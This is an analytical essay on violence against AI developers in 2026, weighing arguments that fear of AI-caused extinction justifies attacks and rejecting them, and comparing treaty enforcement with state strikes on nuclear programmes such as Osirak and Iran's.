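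The police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident", and the FBI joined the investigation. They had not publicly named a suspect when IBTimes UK published *Home of US Politician Supporting Data Centres Shot* soon afterwards.

The attacker was too late to influence the rezoning and could only hope to frighten Gibson or his colleagues into changing their minds. Gibson said the shooting would not deter him, and he attended a council meeting that evening under extra security. The effect on other officials is harder to know. Resignations by abortion clinic staff could at least be counted, but a councillor who stays quiet about the next data centre out of fear will probably not say so.

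### Which attacks were about AI

Moreno-Gama's document makes his motive fairly clear. The Indianapolis note is three words long and gives no reason. The best evidence that the attacker cared about the neighbourhood is that the attack came just after the commission's decision and targeted the councillor whose district would get the data centre. But someone who feared human extinction from AI could have left the same note, because AI companies need data centres.

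| Incident | Damage | Evidence of motive | Likely motive | Known effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis, 6 April | Two doors | A short note and the timing | Local planning and pollution | None |
| San Francisco, 10 April | A burnt gate | A document in three parts | Fear of extinction | None |
| San Francisco, 12 April | None reported | None | Apparently unrelated | None |

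Only the attack on Altman was clearly about AI itself, judging by two hypothetical cases. If the data centre in Martindale-Brightwood only stored bank records, it would still make noise, use electricity and water, and occupy a site that residents might want for something else, so most of the objections to it would remain. If a company could instead train the most powerful AI on a single laptop, those objections would disappear, but a person who expected AI to kill everyone would be at least as frightened as before.

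The two kinds of objection overlap, because companies want so many data centres to meet the demand for AI. IBTimes UK cites Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University and says that data centres increasingly attract extremists with anti-technology, anti-government and environmental views. One person could easily hold all three. The article also mentions worries about utility bills and confidential deals with power companies, and a growing distrust of large technology firms.

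People also fear that AI will take their jobs or that armies will use it. The Indianapolis note and the passages that Villalobos quotes from Moreno-Gama's document mention neither fear. In the Indianapolis dispute, jobs were one of the developer's main arguments for building.

Someone who opposes only a local data centre may be content for AI companies to build the same thing in another state, so he is neither a rival builder nor an abolitionist. A developer can satisfy him by moving the site, making it quieter or paying for its own electricity, but none of these changes would satisfy an abolitionist.

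### What lawful opponents achieved

Lawful opponents of data centres have had some success. Wu describes crowded town halls and organised protests from Maryland to Oklahoma. In Michigan, a town's zoning decision blocked a proposed data centre, and the developers sued the town in 2025. Campaigners and politicians have proposed local, state and federal moratoriums. On the day of the Indianapolis shooting, Maine's House of Representatives voted to block most data centres in the state until November 2027.

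These victories were incomplete, because a court could overturn the Michigan decision and a vote in one chamber is not enough to make a law. In Indianapolis, the residents lost despite months of protest. The lawful campaigns still did better than the shooting, which came after the residents' defeat and did not reverse it. We cannot work out a success rate from these examples, because there were many more peaceful campaigns than attacks and journalists are more likely to cover the campaigns that win.

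A local victory can satisfy residents without slowing AI development much. If the Michigan developers build in the next county instead, the town's residents will have got everything they asked for, but an abolitionist will have gained only the time it took to find a new site. Maine's moratorium would last about 19 months and leave companies free to build in the other 49 states. It would slow AI development noticeably only if many other states did the same, or if suitable sites with enough electricity were already hard to find.

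Governments can also put pressure on an AI company directly. The day before the attack on Altman's home, Florida officials announced an investigation into OpenAI over allegations that someone may have used ChatGPT to help plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. The state's attorney general said the investigation would also look at wider risks to national security. Such an investigation can force a company to hand over documents and change its product. Officials can also use it to act on fears about AI without anyone having to agree that AI could cause human extinction.

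### How people reacted

Groups that warn about AI quickly condemned the attack on Altman. The president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said the same day that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. Moreno-Gama had used the online forum of PauseAI, which wants a halt to advanced AI development. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages since joining roughly two years earlier. None of them explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Discord, the company that hosts the forum, banned him.

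PauseAI had an obvious interest in playing down its connection to Moreno-Gama, but 34 messages in two years is not many, and his lawyer also says his public advocacy had been peaceful. Unlike the Basque anti-nuclear organisations, both groups promptly condemned the violence, which may limit the harm to their cause. People who fear extinction from AI have since argued among themselves about whether their own warnings encourage such attacks.

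Altman published a photograph of his family and wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

The federal government treated the attack as one on the economy as well as on a person. Matt Cobo, then acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, promised to protect "our nation's innovation leaders" and the companies that drive the economy. If Moreno-Gama hoped to weaken official support for AI companies, he seems to have strengthened it, at least at first, as the campaigners against Huntingdon Life Sciences did for that company.

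In Indianapolis, the council president called the shooting "an alarming and unacceptable escalation", and the local congressman also condemned it. Metrobloks said it was shocked. But one man who described the city as his hometown wrote online that someone had shot at Gibson for supporting the "poisoning" of the city, since people do not like being poisoned. He stated this motive as fact, although the police had not named a suspect. One post doesn't show how many people agreed with him, but it does show that an attack on an unpopular project can attract some approval even when a child was in the house.

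### Counting attacks

The number of attacks in that week of April depends on the definition. There was one if only AI companies and their staff count as targets, and two if local officials who approve data centres also count. Carelessly including the gunfire on 12 April would make three, and counting Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters separately could bring the total to four.

Extrapolating from two attacks in seven days to 104 a year gives a bad estimate, because the week stands out only because of those attacks. If a researcher had instead chosen a year in advance and found two attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about one every four years to about seven a year, assuming attacks happen independently and at a steady rate. Even a careful count of so few attacks could not show whether they were freak events or a regular danger.

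Attacks may not be independent either, since one can inspire another. The Indianapolis shooting probably did not inspire Moreno-Gama, who checked into his San Francisco hotel the same day and so had most likely planned his trip before he could have heard about it. But in his document he called on others to act, and if anyone did, one person's decision could lead to several attacks.

News coverage also distorts the count. A small fire at a gate made national news because the gate was Sam Altman's. The same fire at an unknown engineer's home might have appeared only in a local paper, and an anonymous threat to a town councillor may never be reported. If reporters become more interested in violence against AI, the number of known attacks could rise even if the real number stayed the same.

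A real rise in attacks could mean that people who fear AI are becoming more willing to use violence, or that there are more of them. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how many people fear AI and separate them from people who object to the noise from data centres.

Judging whether AI attracts unusual violence would also require counting attacks by the same rules used for other causes. Jacobson and Royer's count of attacks on American abortion clinics averages about ten a year, but it leaves out shootings in which nobody died. That rule would exclude the shots that narrowly missed a councillor and his son, but would probably include the firebomb at Altman's gate.

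## Why AI rather than any other rival

Churches, political parties, companies and governments all try to shape the future, and all have opponents who reject their values. A missionary church wants other people's grandchildren to hold beliefs that those people consider false. Supporters and opponents of gay marriage often find each other's values appalling. Yet people in such quarrels nearly always vote, argue, sue or move away. The sceptic concludes that hating a project's values does not explain violence. Anyone who predicts attacks on AI developers therefore has to give a reason that applies to AI developers but not to these other groups.

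People sometimes attack unpopular institutions and individuals. In 2025 gunmen killed a Democratic legislator in Minnesota and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. A company as famous as OpenAI would probably attract an occasional attacker even if nobody had heard of superintelligence, so only violence beyond that needs a special reason.

Four features of AI might give states or groups a reason to attack its development rather than another rival. The winner could make its values permanent, opposition might become useless after a certain date, bystanders everywhere share the risk, and the work depends on a few large sites. A feature can explain extra attacks only if it matters to potential attackers and doesn't apply equally well to the many things people leave alone.

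### Values that nobody could undo

A party that wins an election can lose the next one. If it has an even chance of losing each time, it stays in office for two terms on average. If it bends the rules until its chance of losing is one in ten, the average rises to ten terms. A singleton, meaning a single power in control of the world, would never lose. The fear that AI could lead to such permanent rule rests on the belief that whoever builds the first AI can take over the world. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* describes this belief and concludes that building the first AI is "the ultimate arms race".

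A rival builder worries about this only if he expects a takeoff with a single winner, thinks the winner will succeed in giving its AI the intended goals, and dislikes those goals. An abolitionist who expects the builders to lose control does not care whose values they meant to put in, because he expects the permanent result to be extinction.

Other conflicts also have permanent stakes. Someone who believes that a rival church leads people to eternal damnation has as much to fear as anyone who dreads a singleton. Europeans once fought long wars partly over religion, but in most of the world people with such beliefs now live together peacefully. Millions of people believe that every abortion is an irreversible killing, but very few of them have attacked a clinic. The closest comparison may be a dictatorship, whose opponents sometimes take up arms because they cannot vote it out.

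### A date after which opposition is useless

Opponents of a new government can usually wait to see how it behaves, but people who expect an AI takeoff can't, because protests, lawsuits and bombings would all be useless afterwards.

A near deadline makes lawful methods look worse. If a campaign for a worldwide ban needs five years and the chance of a takeoff is 10% each year, the campaign has a 59% chance of finishing before a takeoff happens. If the chance of a takeoff is 50% each year, this falls to 3%. But someone who despairs of campaigning may overlook that the deadline does not make an attack more effective.

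Other causes also have deadlines, such as the opening of a nuclear plant or the felling of an ancient forest. But opponents of a plant can still try to close it after it opens. An AI takeoff would be unusual because it could leave its opponents unable to try anything.

### Bystanders on the other side of the world

In an essay written after the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home, Yudkowsky sorted dangerous products by whom they endanger. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would normally leave the matter to them and the company. Cigarette smoke harms people nearby, so different cities and countries can try different laws. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he concludes that only international agreements can deal with it.

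A person can share this grievance simply by believing that AI can harm people who do not use it. Losing a job to an AI in a foreign data centre would be enough, and that could happen without a takeoff. Foreigners also lack some of the usual peaceful remedies. For example, a translator in Brazil cannot vote for the American politicians who regulate OpenAI.

Carbon emissions, nuclear weapons and research on dangerous viruses also pose a worldwide danger. Such dangers give a great many people a grievance, but few of those people become violent. Environmentalists have warned of worldwide disaster for decades, yet only a tiny part of the movement turned to violence, and those who did mostly attacked property.

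### A few large sites

The size of AI data centres affects attackers' opportunities more than their motives. A very large building is easy to see, whether or not the attacker expects an AI takeoff, and its neighbours may dislike the noise. But power stations, refineries and airports are also large and conspicuous, so size alone does not explain why someone would attack AI in particular.

The concentration of AI hardware may help lawmakers more than attackers. Yudkowsky's organisation has drafted a treaty that would put all the specialised chips for the largest AIs in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Inspectors can watch a few enormous buildings much more easily than millions of laptops, but the plan works only if no country offers developers somewhere else to build.

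| Feature of AI | Who would have to believe it | What else it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent values | People who expect a takeoff with one winner | Dictatorships and, for some believers, rival religions |
| A deadline | People who expect a takeoff soon | Nuclear plants about to open, forests that loggers are about to cut |
| Bystanders everywhere at risk | People who think AI can harm those who do not use it | Carbon emissions, nuclear weapons, virus research |
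| A few large sites | Almost anyone | Power stations, refineries, airports |

### Who expects a takeoff in 2026

The table supports the sceptic. The features that most distinguish AI from other rivals, permanence and the deadline, motivate only people who expect a takeoff. Worldwide risk and large sites can motivate many more people, but they apply equally to industries that people seldom attack. In 2012, when very few people had heard of a takeoff, this was a nearly conclusive argument for the sceptic.

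The group has grown since then. A few hundred academics, Nobel laureates, retired admirals and others have signed a statement saying that AI could cause human extinction and that this should be taken as seriously as nuclear war. OpenAI's founders were arguing about an "AGI dictatorship" in 2017. Yudkowsky says that American politicians who had proposed a national halt to new data centres asked for his opinion, and that he told them a superintelligence in another country could kill people just as easily. The politicians later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

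Progress in AI has also made the forecasts easier to believe. Yudkowsky's example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. He thinks people in 2024 would have dismissed a prediction of such a model as fantasy.

None of this shows how many people expect a takeoff. A scientist might sign the statement without expecting one, because even a 5% risk of extinction deserves attention. Yudkowsky also cites surveys in which most people consider superintelligence a terrible idea, but those people may not expect anyone to build it soon. Surely far fewer people expect a sudden takeoff with one winner than worry about AI. But some of them run AI companies or advise governments, so a sceptic can no longer assume they are a small group without power.

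### From extinction to violence

A larger group matters more if the belief itself pushes people towards violence. Some critics of the AI safety movement think it does, and their argument runs as follows:

1. AI is likely to kill everyone.
2. Violence against its developers would make this less likely.
3. People should do whatever makes it less likely.
4. Therefore anyone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone should commit violence.

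*The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence*, an essay from April 2026, argues that violence follows rationally from expecting AI to cause a catastrophe. "Doomers" is a common and often mocking name for people who expect this.

Other critics reverse the argument and say that people who warn of extinction cannot really believe their warnings, because they are not attacking anyone. *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it* calls this reasoning infuriating. Its writer believes the warnings and is not violent, so the argument fails in at least one case, and the conversation then turns to whether the writer is lying.

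The same writer thinks the argument comes from a sensible habit, since people are right to be wary of ideas that seem to demand drastic acts. But this habit is a poor test of whether an idea is true, because a diagnosis, for example, can be correct even if the patient's family might attack the doctor over it.

One critic in an online discussion took the argument to its extreme, saying that if extinction is certain, any act with some chance of preventing it is worthwhile, however bad the side effects. Since no act can prevent a certain extinction, the critic must mean that extinction is certain unless somebody acts. But then peaceful acts might prevent it too, and a person should choose the best option rather than any act that might work.

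### Whether violence would help

Suppose a campaign for a worldwide ban has a 5% chance of saving everyone, and an attack by itself has a 0.1% chance. If the attack reduces the campaign's chance even to 4.9%, it does slightly more harm than good. These figures are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on how likely extinction is, because a greater danger increases the importance of the gain and the loss equally.

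Yudkowsky made the same point by asking how sure a parent must be that a child has terminal cancer before starting to kill puppies. The parent's certainty makes no difference, he wrote, because "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". A reader objected that the attacker sees the head of an AI company as one of the causes of the danger, not an unrelated victim. The reader was probably right about how such people think, so persuading them requires explaining why removing one cause would leave the danger in place.

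According to Yudkowsky, AI development would continue if any one person or company stopped, because everyone in the industry is replaceable. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would appoint someone else. If Google's founders closed it, other companies would hire the researchers and buy the chips. He contrasts this with coal, where preventing one power station leaves the world a little less warm. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. On this view, only a law that binds every developer in every country can help.

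A participant in the discussion of *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it* said that an attacker also has to assume that violence can change the outcome or its timing, that the people within reach have enough influence over the outcome, and that no backlash will make things worse. The participant thought there was less than a 1% chance that losing every senior executive at the leading laboratories would stop AI development, and a better than even chance that it would set back the effort to reduce the risk.

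Violence might also increase the danger directly. Frightened executives could hurry to finish, companies could shut out independent auditors for security reasons, and the Chinese government could refuse to discuss AI with anyone it associated with terrorism. These are guesses, but each outcome would make a worldwide ban harder to reach.

### Buying a little time

Yudkowsky's argument shows that an attack would not prevent extinction, but it leaves open whether delaying extinction would be worth something. A commenter on *Terrorism is bad actually* raised the case of someone who thinks that international cooperation is hopeless and the end is near. To that person, violence might seem worthwhile if it gave people another month or two of normal life, even if it could not save anyone in the long run. The commenter did not want anyone to act on this reasoning, but thought that the usual worries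 about AI were not enough to reject it.

The argument for an attack works only if the attacker is almost sure that a ban is impossible or that attacking would barely reduce the chance of one. In a 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky estimated that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more. Suppose a ban would delay superhuman AI by those 30 years, or 360 months, and an attack would delay it by one month. The attack would then lose more time than it gained, on average, if it lowered the chance of a ban by more than one in 360, or about 0.3 percentage points.

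Few people have grounds for such confidence. In the 1940s and 1950s, some thought that only a world dictatorship could keep every country from acquiring nuclear weapons. Governments instead built a system of agreements that greatly slowed the weapons' spread, and even the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that this happened only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, so governments may not act on AI until there has been a catastrophe. That is a good reason to doubt that a ban will come in time, but it doesn't make failure certain.

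The delay is also doubtful, since another developer may be only weeks behind. The victims would certainly die, and their families would not get a month of normal life.

### A rule for everyone with a cause

Some people would reject violence even if it made extinction less likely. *Terrorism is bad actually* points out that everyone thinks their own cause is the most important. Many people in history have believed they were saving the world, and some were right. If they had all used violence and nobody had restrained them, the agreement to settle disputes with words would have collapsed. The rule against violence therefore has to bind even people whose cause really is the most important, because the others are just as sure of theirs.

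A rule that permitted violence whenever the stakes seemed high enough would permit it on both sides of the AI debate. In an online discussion of the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one participant estimated that a 30-year ban would cause between 1.9 and 3.8 billion deaths if only a superintelligence could cure ageing. The participant said that someone with these beliefs might regard the ban as mass murder. Such a person could use the critics' argument to justify attacking the politicians who propose the ban.

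In the 2011 discussion of *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk*, one participant wrote that countless people have thought they must kill a peaceful person to save the world, and that there is no evidence any of them was ever right. By this argument, anyone who reaches that conclusion should suspect a mistake, even if they cannot find it. Another participant warned that allies will not trust someone known to abandon ethics whenever the world seems to be at stake. This matters for AI because a ban would require a great deal of trust.

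One participant rejected the idea that violence is never a proper answer to bad arguments. He imagined a country with slavery in which a powerful speaker is winning support for atrocities against the slaves, and thought that killing the speaker would be right. This is a serious objection to complete pacifism, but the slaves in his example cannot vote or go to court, whereas opponents of AI can do both in many countries. When the discussion returned to AI, he said he was not qualified to make such a decision and would only inform the authorities and competent researchers.

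Another commenter on *Terrorism is bad actually* thought that the moral objection was the only real one, and that people in AI safety avoid violence simply because they dislike it. Yudkowsky also said no when people asked whether terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI. A moral rule has the advantage of not depending on the state of the industry, whereas the argument that attacks are useless would weaken if one project got years ahead of all the others.

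These replies answer the critics' argument, but someone could still act on it. A participant in the 2011 discussion said the danger is that talk of violence will encourage mentally unstable people, not that careful reasoners will do terrible things. Yudkowsky accepts that the movement's leaders must ask their followers to stay peaceful. But he does not think the risk of a violent reaction is a reason to stop discussing a danger, because no movement can control every disturbed person who hears about it.

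Critics who insist that violence follows logically from fear of extinction have a similar responsibility, because they are also speaking to frightened people. Yudkowsky noticed that some supporters of rapid AI development taunted their opponents for not being violent, both before and after the attack on Altman's home. He reasoned that the supporters would not do this if they expected violence to slow AI down.

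### Air strikes to enforce a treaty

Critics who associate the fear of extinction with violence often cite Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He thought this was far too little and proposed an indefinite worldwide halt, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the largest clusters of AI chips and track every chip sold. They would also limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the limit as training methods became more efficient.

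If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Countries with nuclear weapons should even accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* criticised Yudkowsky for wanting people to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the nuclear war his plan might cause. In a note added on 31 March, he denied proposing nuclear strikes. He meant that the allies should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and should announce this well in advance so that nobody misjudged them. But he had caused some of the confusion himself by speaking off the cuff about a treaty that involved the use of nuclear weapons. He has since withdrawn the remark and apologised.

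Whether such a treaty is worth its risks depends heavily on how likely extinction is. A participant in the discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* put the chance of extinction at about 1% and thought this made the proposals "deranged", but said everyone would support them if the chance were 50% or more. Someone replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, and that this would justify several decades of safety research.

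A rough calculation shows that both have a point. Suppose that enforcing the treaty adds a 2% chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If the risk of extinction is 1%, a perfectly effective treaty would prevent only as many expected deaths as it causes. If the risk is 50%, it would prevent four billion, or 50 times as many. The calculation leaves out future generations, whose loss would make extinction worse than any war with survivors.

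Another reader compared AI to a flight. If the trip is worth 10 to a passenger and dying is worth −1,000, he should board only if his chance of survival is at least about 99%. By the same standard, nobody should build an AI that has more than about a 1% chance of killing everyone. But a passenger who refuses to board does not have to stop the other passengers by force. Forcibly stopping others from building AI is harder to justify than choosing not to build it, so it would require either a higher risk or a way to enforce the ban with fewer downsides.

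Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt his proposal. He wrote that he expected everyone to die.

### Lawful force and private violence

In another note, dated 30 March 2023, Yudkowsky admitted that every law ultimately rests on force but insisted that lawful and unlawful force are different. His example was a city councillor who enforces planning rules that he himself thinks are wrong. He would not endorse shooting the councillor, and he said a gunman who called the councillor violent would be misusing language. Three years later, someone fired at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre.

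Yudkowsky's distinction depends on people being able to learn the law and avoid lawful force. He did not claim that such force is always right, and he allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery.

One commenter was not convinced, arguing that a person shot by a police officer is just as dead as any other victim. The commenter, a German who had spent time in Iran and South Africa, was not reassured by something being legal. But the commenter praised Yudkowsky's frankness, saying that anyone who wants a treaty to work has to accept violent enforcement if diplomacy fails.

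A reader of his later essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that governments always provide it. The reader argued that Parliament was justified in using force against Charles I in the English Civil War because it was defending rules the king had broken. A government that ignores its own laws can be as unpredictable as a private attacker. This is a good objection, and it means that force is not lawful merely because a state uses it.

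The proposal to strike countries outside the treaty is harder to defend legally. In another discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a commenter pointed out that it goes far beyond enforcing a treaty against its members. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be extraordinary, since most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, but he cited Israel's 1981 air strike on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent. No one holds a monopoly on legitimate force between countries, as a state does within its borders, so a coalition that strikes an outsider is both making the rule and enforcing it.

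The possible uses of force against AI developers therefore differ in more than who carries them out:

| Use of force | Does the target know the rule? | Has its government accepted the rule? | Does it stop every developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests under a national ban | Yes | Yes | No, only those in that country |
| Strike on a treaty member that breaks the treaty | Yes | Yes | Only if every country able to build AI has joined |
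| Strike on an outsider after a public warning | Yes | No | Only if the allies can act against every outsider |
| Secret sabotage by one government | No | No | No, it spares that government's own developers |
| Private attack | No | No | No |

Treaty enforcement and private violence are easy to tell apart on these tests. People can support the arrests without approving of a firebomb, just as they can support taxes without approving of robbery. The air strike on a country outside the treaty is much closer to an ordinary act of war, even if the allies announce it in advance.

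People were still arguing about the "rogue datacenter" line after the attack on Altman's home. In an April 2026 discussion of the line, the AI engineer John Alioto accused Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, of misstating Yudkowsky's position.

Secret sabotage by a single government is more like a private attack than a treaty. A government that sabotages a foreign project while continuing its own cannot claim to be enforcing a rule for everyone. But it may not need to make that claim if it wants to win the race rather than end it, since it then has no reason to stop every developer. It can also do far more damage to a competitor than any private group could.

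## When states attack a rival's programme

Governments have bombed, sabotaged or planned to destroy one another's nuclear programmes since the Second World War. A nuclear weapon can quickly make its owner much stronger, as some people expect AI to do, so these cases are the closest precedent for a state that wants to stop a competitor's AI project. They include several crises in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it.

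### A promise that a rising state cannot make

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so they can usually both do better by agreeing in advance how to share it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein explains this with a bargaining model that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. Suppose two states want the same pot of resources, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy a fifth of it. Each then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives both more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

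Wars still happen, and the model provides two main possible explanations. The states may disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no division of the pot can give both that much. Or they may find a deal that both prefer to war but not trust each other to keep it, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

A commitment problem is especially likely when one state is growing stronger. The rising state can promise to stay content with its present share, and may mean it, but nobody can hold it to the promise once it is stronger. The declining state knows this and may decide to fight while its chances are still good. Some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it expected Russia to gain on it.

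A simple condition shows when this happens. Let p1 be the declining state's chance of winning a war now and p2 its chance later. Let c be the cost of war as a share of the pot, and W the weight of the future compared with the present. Suppose the rising state offers the whole pot today to avoid a war. The declining state then gets 1 now, but later it gets only what it could win by fighting at that point, which is p2 − c, or nothing if that is negative. If it fights now, it expects p1 − c both now and later. It therefore attacks, even though the other side has offered it everything, if:

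(p1 − c)(1 + W) > 1 + W × max(0, p2 − c)

In the table, the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

| Weight of the future (W) | Cost of war (c) | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Wait |
| 9 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 1.9 | Attack |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Wait |
| 39 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Attack |

A state that gives the present and the future equal weight does not attack, but one that gives the future nine times as much weight as the present does. Raising the cost to 0.55, as the prospect of nuclear retaliation might, deters the second state, but a state that gives the future more than 19 times as much weight still attacks. Only a cost of at least 0.6, which would cancel everything the state could expect to win, deters it however much it cares about the future.

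The formula subtracts the damage from war in both periods, so it assumes that the damage lasts. This assumption fits a nuclear war much better than an air raid. If the formula subtracted the 0.55 only once, attacking at W = 9 would be worth 5.45 and waiting 2.25, so the state would attack.

The rising state can keep the peace more easily if its strength grows slowly. With W at 9 and the cost at 0.1, offering the other side the whole pot today makes up for a fall in its chances from 0.6 to about 0.54, but not for a larger fall. Fearon argued in 1996 that rational states may be able to bargain through a gradual shift in power, and that sudden jumps are more dangerous. A fast shift also gives the declining state less time to arm, find allies or reach a settlement.

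In this model, the declining state never attacks if its chances do not fall at all. An agreement that reliably stopped the rival from growing stronger would therefore remove the motive for war. But some compromises themselves shift power. For example, a deal that lets a state keep part of its nuclear programme also lets it keep some of the means to build a bomb later.

Bombing a reactor usually only delays a rival's programme, but the model treats an attack as a war that settles the matter for good. Suppose a state expects to lose 0.4 of the pot each year once its rival has a bomb, and would lose 0.3 by carrying out a strike. The strike is worthwhile if it delays the bomb by three years, which saves the state 1.2, but not if it delays the bomb by six months, which saves only 0.2.

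### From Norway to Syria

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The earliest were against Germany's programme. British commandos failed to destroy a plant in occupied Norway in 1942, and Allied bombing the next year delayed its production by a few months. In 1944, saboteurs sank a ferry carrying material and equipment from the plant.

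The best-known target is Osirak, a research reactor that France supplied to Iraq. In 1977, Israel proposed to Iran that they jointly strike Iraqi nuclear sites, but Iran was not interested. After Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, Iranian jets bombed the reactor but did little damage. Israel destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Many governments and experts condemned the Israeli raid because the reactor was officially for peaceful use and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was supposed to monitor it.

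People still disagree about whether the destruction of Osirak slowed Iraq's nuclear programme. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank that views such strikes favourably, cites an American estimate that the raid delayed the programme by three to four years. An unsigned article on the website Geopolitico argues that the raid instead pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret programme spread over many sites, which was harder to watch and attack. UN inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found the programme more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought.

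The secret programme existed, but this does not prove that the raid caused it. Without the raid, Hussein might still have started one, and might have used the reactor as well. The 1991 war shows why concealment matters. American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites, but some facilities escaped undamaged, partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. One enrichment plant survived largely intact until American missiles hit it two years later.

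In September 2007, Israel bombed the single reactor at al-Kibar, which Syria had built with North Korean help. The reactor had not yet started operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more. Few leaders condemned Israel, and some observers concluded that other governments were secretly pleased.

Israel's prime minister had first asked George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. According to Bush's memoir, he thought the air force could easily destroy it, but that attacking a country without warning or a public justification "would create severe blowback". He and the Israelis were considering the same target but disagreed about whether attacking it was worth the consequences.

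Sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities took place between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because attackers often missed or did not know where the most important sites were. The successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb, when an attacker has the weakest legal case because it cannot point to an imminent danger.

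States have also tried sabotage without bombs. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged machines at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and became public in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Such sabotage is easier to deny than an air raid, so it may carry less risk of retaliation. But Iran went on enriching uranium, and Israel and the United States bombed the same plant in 2025.

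### Iran since June 2025

Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined by striking the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran*, published by the American think tank CSIS, explains the timing much as the bargaining model would. Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was growing quickly, while its air defences were in ruins. An attack therefore had an unusually good chance of success, which waiting could have reduced.

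Donald Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. Davenport (2025) reported soon afterwards in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* that early intelligence assessments and the head of the IAEA suggested a delay of perhaps only months. Later estimates fall between these two views, but closer to a delay of months. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* reports that American analysts thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months before the attack, and in nine months to a year after it.

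Destroying three enrichment plants thus added about half a year to the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to. The estimate was still the same in May 2026, almost a year after the strikes. The attackers keep the extra time as long as Iran doesn't rebuild or rush to build a weapon.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. The United States concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leaders and arms industry, although Israel also hit several nuclear sites. Trump said the war was meant to stop Iran from getting a bomb, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) found this unconvincing, because Iran was no longer enriching uranium and its main facilities were badly damaged. Protests in Iran had created the immediate opportunity to attack. If that is right, the war is poor evidence about preventive strikes, since much of it had other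 causes.

Intelligence analysts did not think the new fighting had lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb. One reason may be that the remaining nuclear material is probably buried too deep for American bombs to reach. Some officials and experts think the estimate is too pessimistic. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that Iran could no longer defend its sites if it tried to build a weapon. The former inspector David Albright says bombing can't destroy knowledge, but he thinks Israel destroyed know-how by killing leading nuclear scientists, which made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

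A truce in the war in April led to an interim ceasefire agreement, but *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?* (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026) reports that fighting resumed on 7 July, only weeks after the two sides signed it. *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that American intelligence agencies judged that month that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position. Even an attack that delays a programme may therefore fail to persuade the government to give it up.

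### What the attackers can no longer see

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day. Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 inspectors still could not say where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium was or describe its condition. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. The IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of the material, but that is not evidence of diversion.

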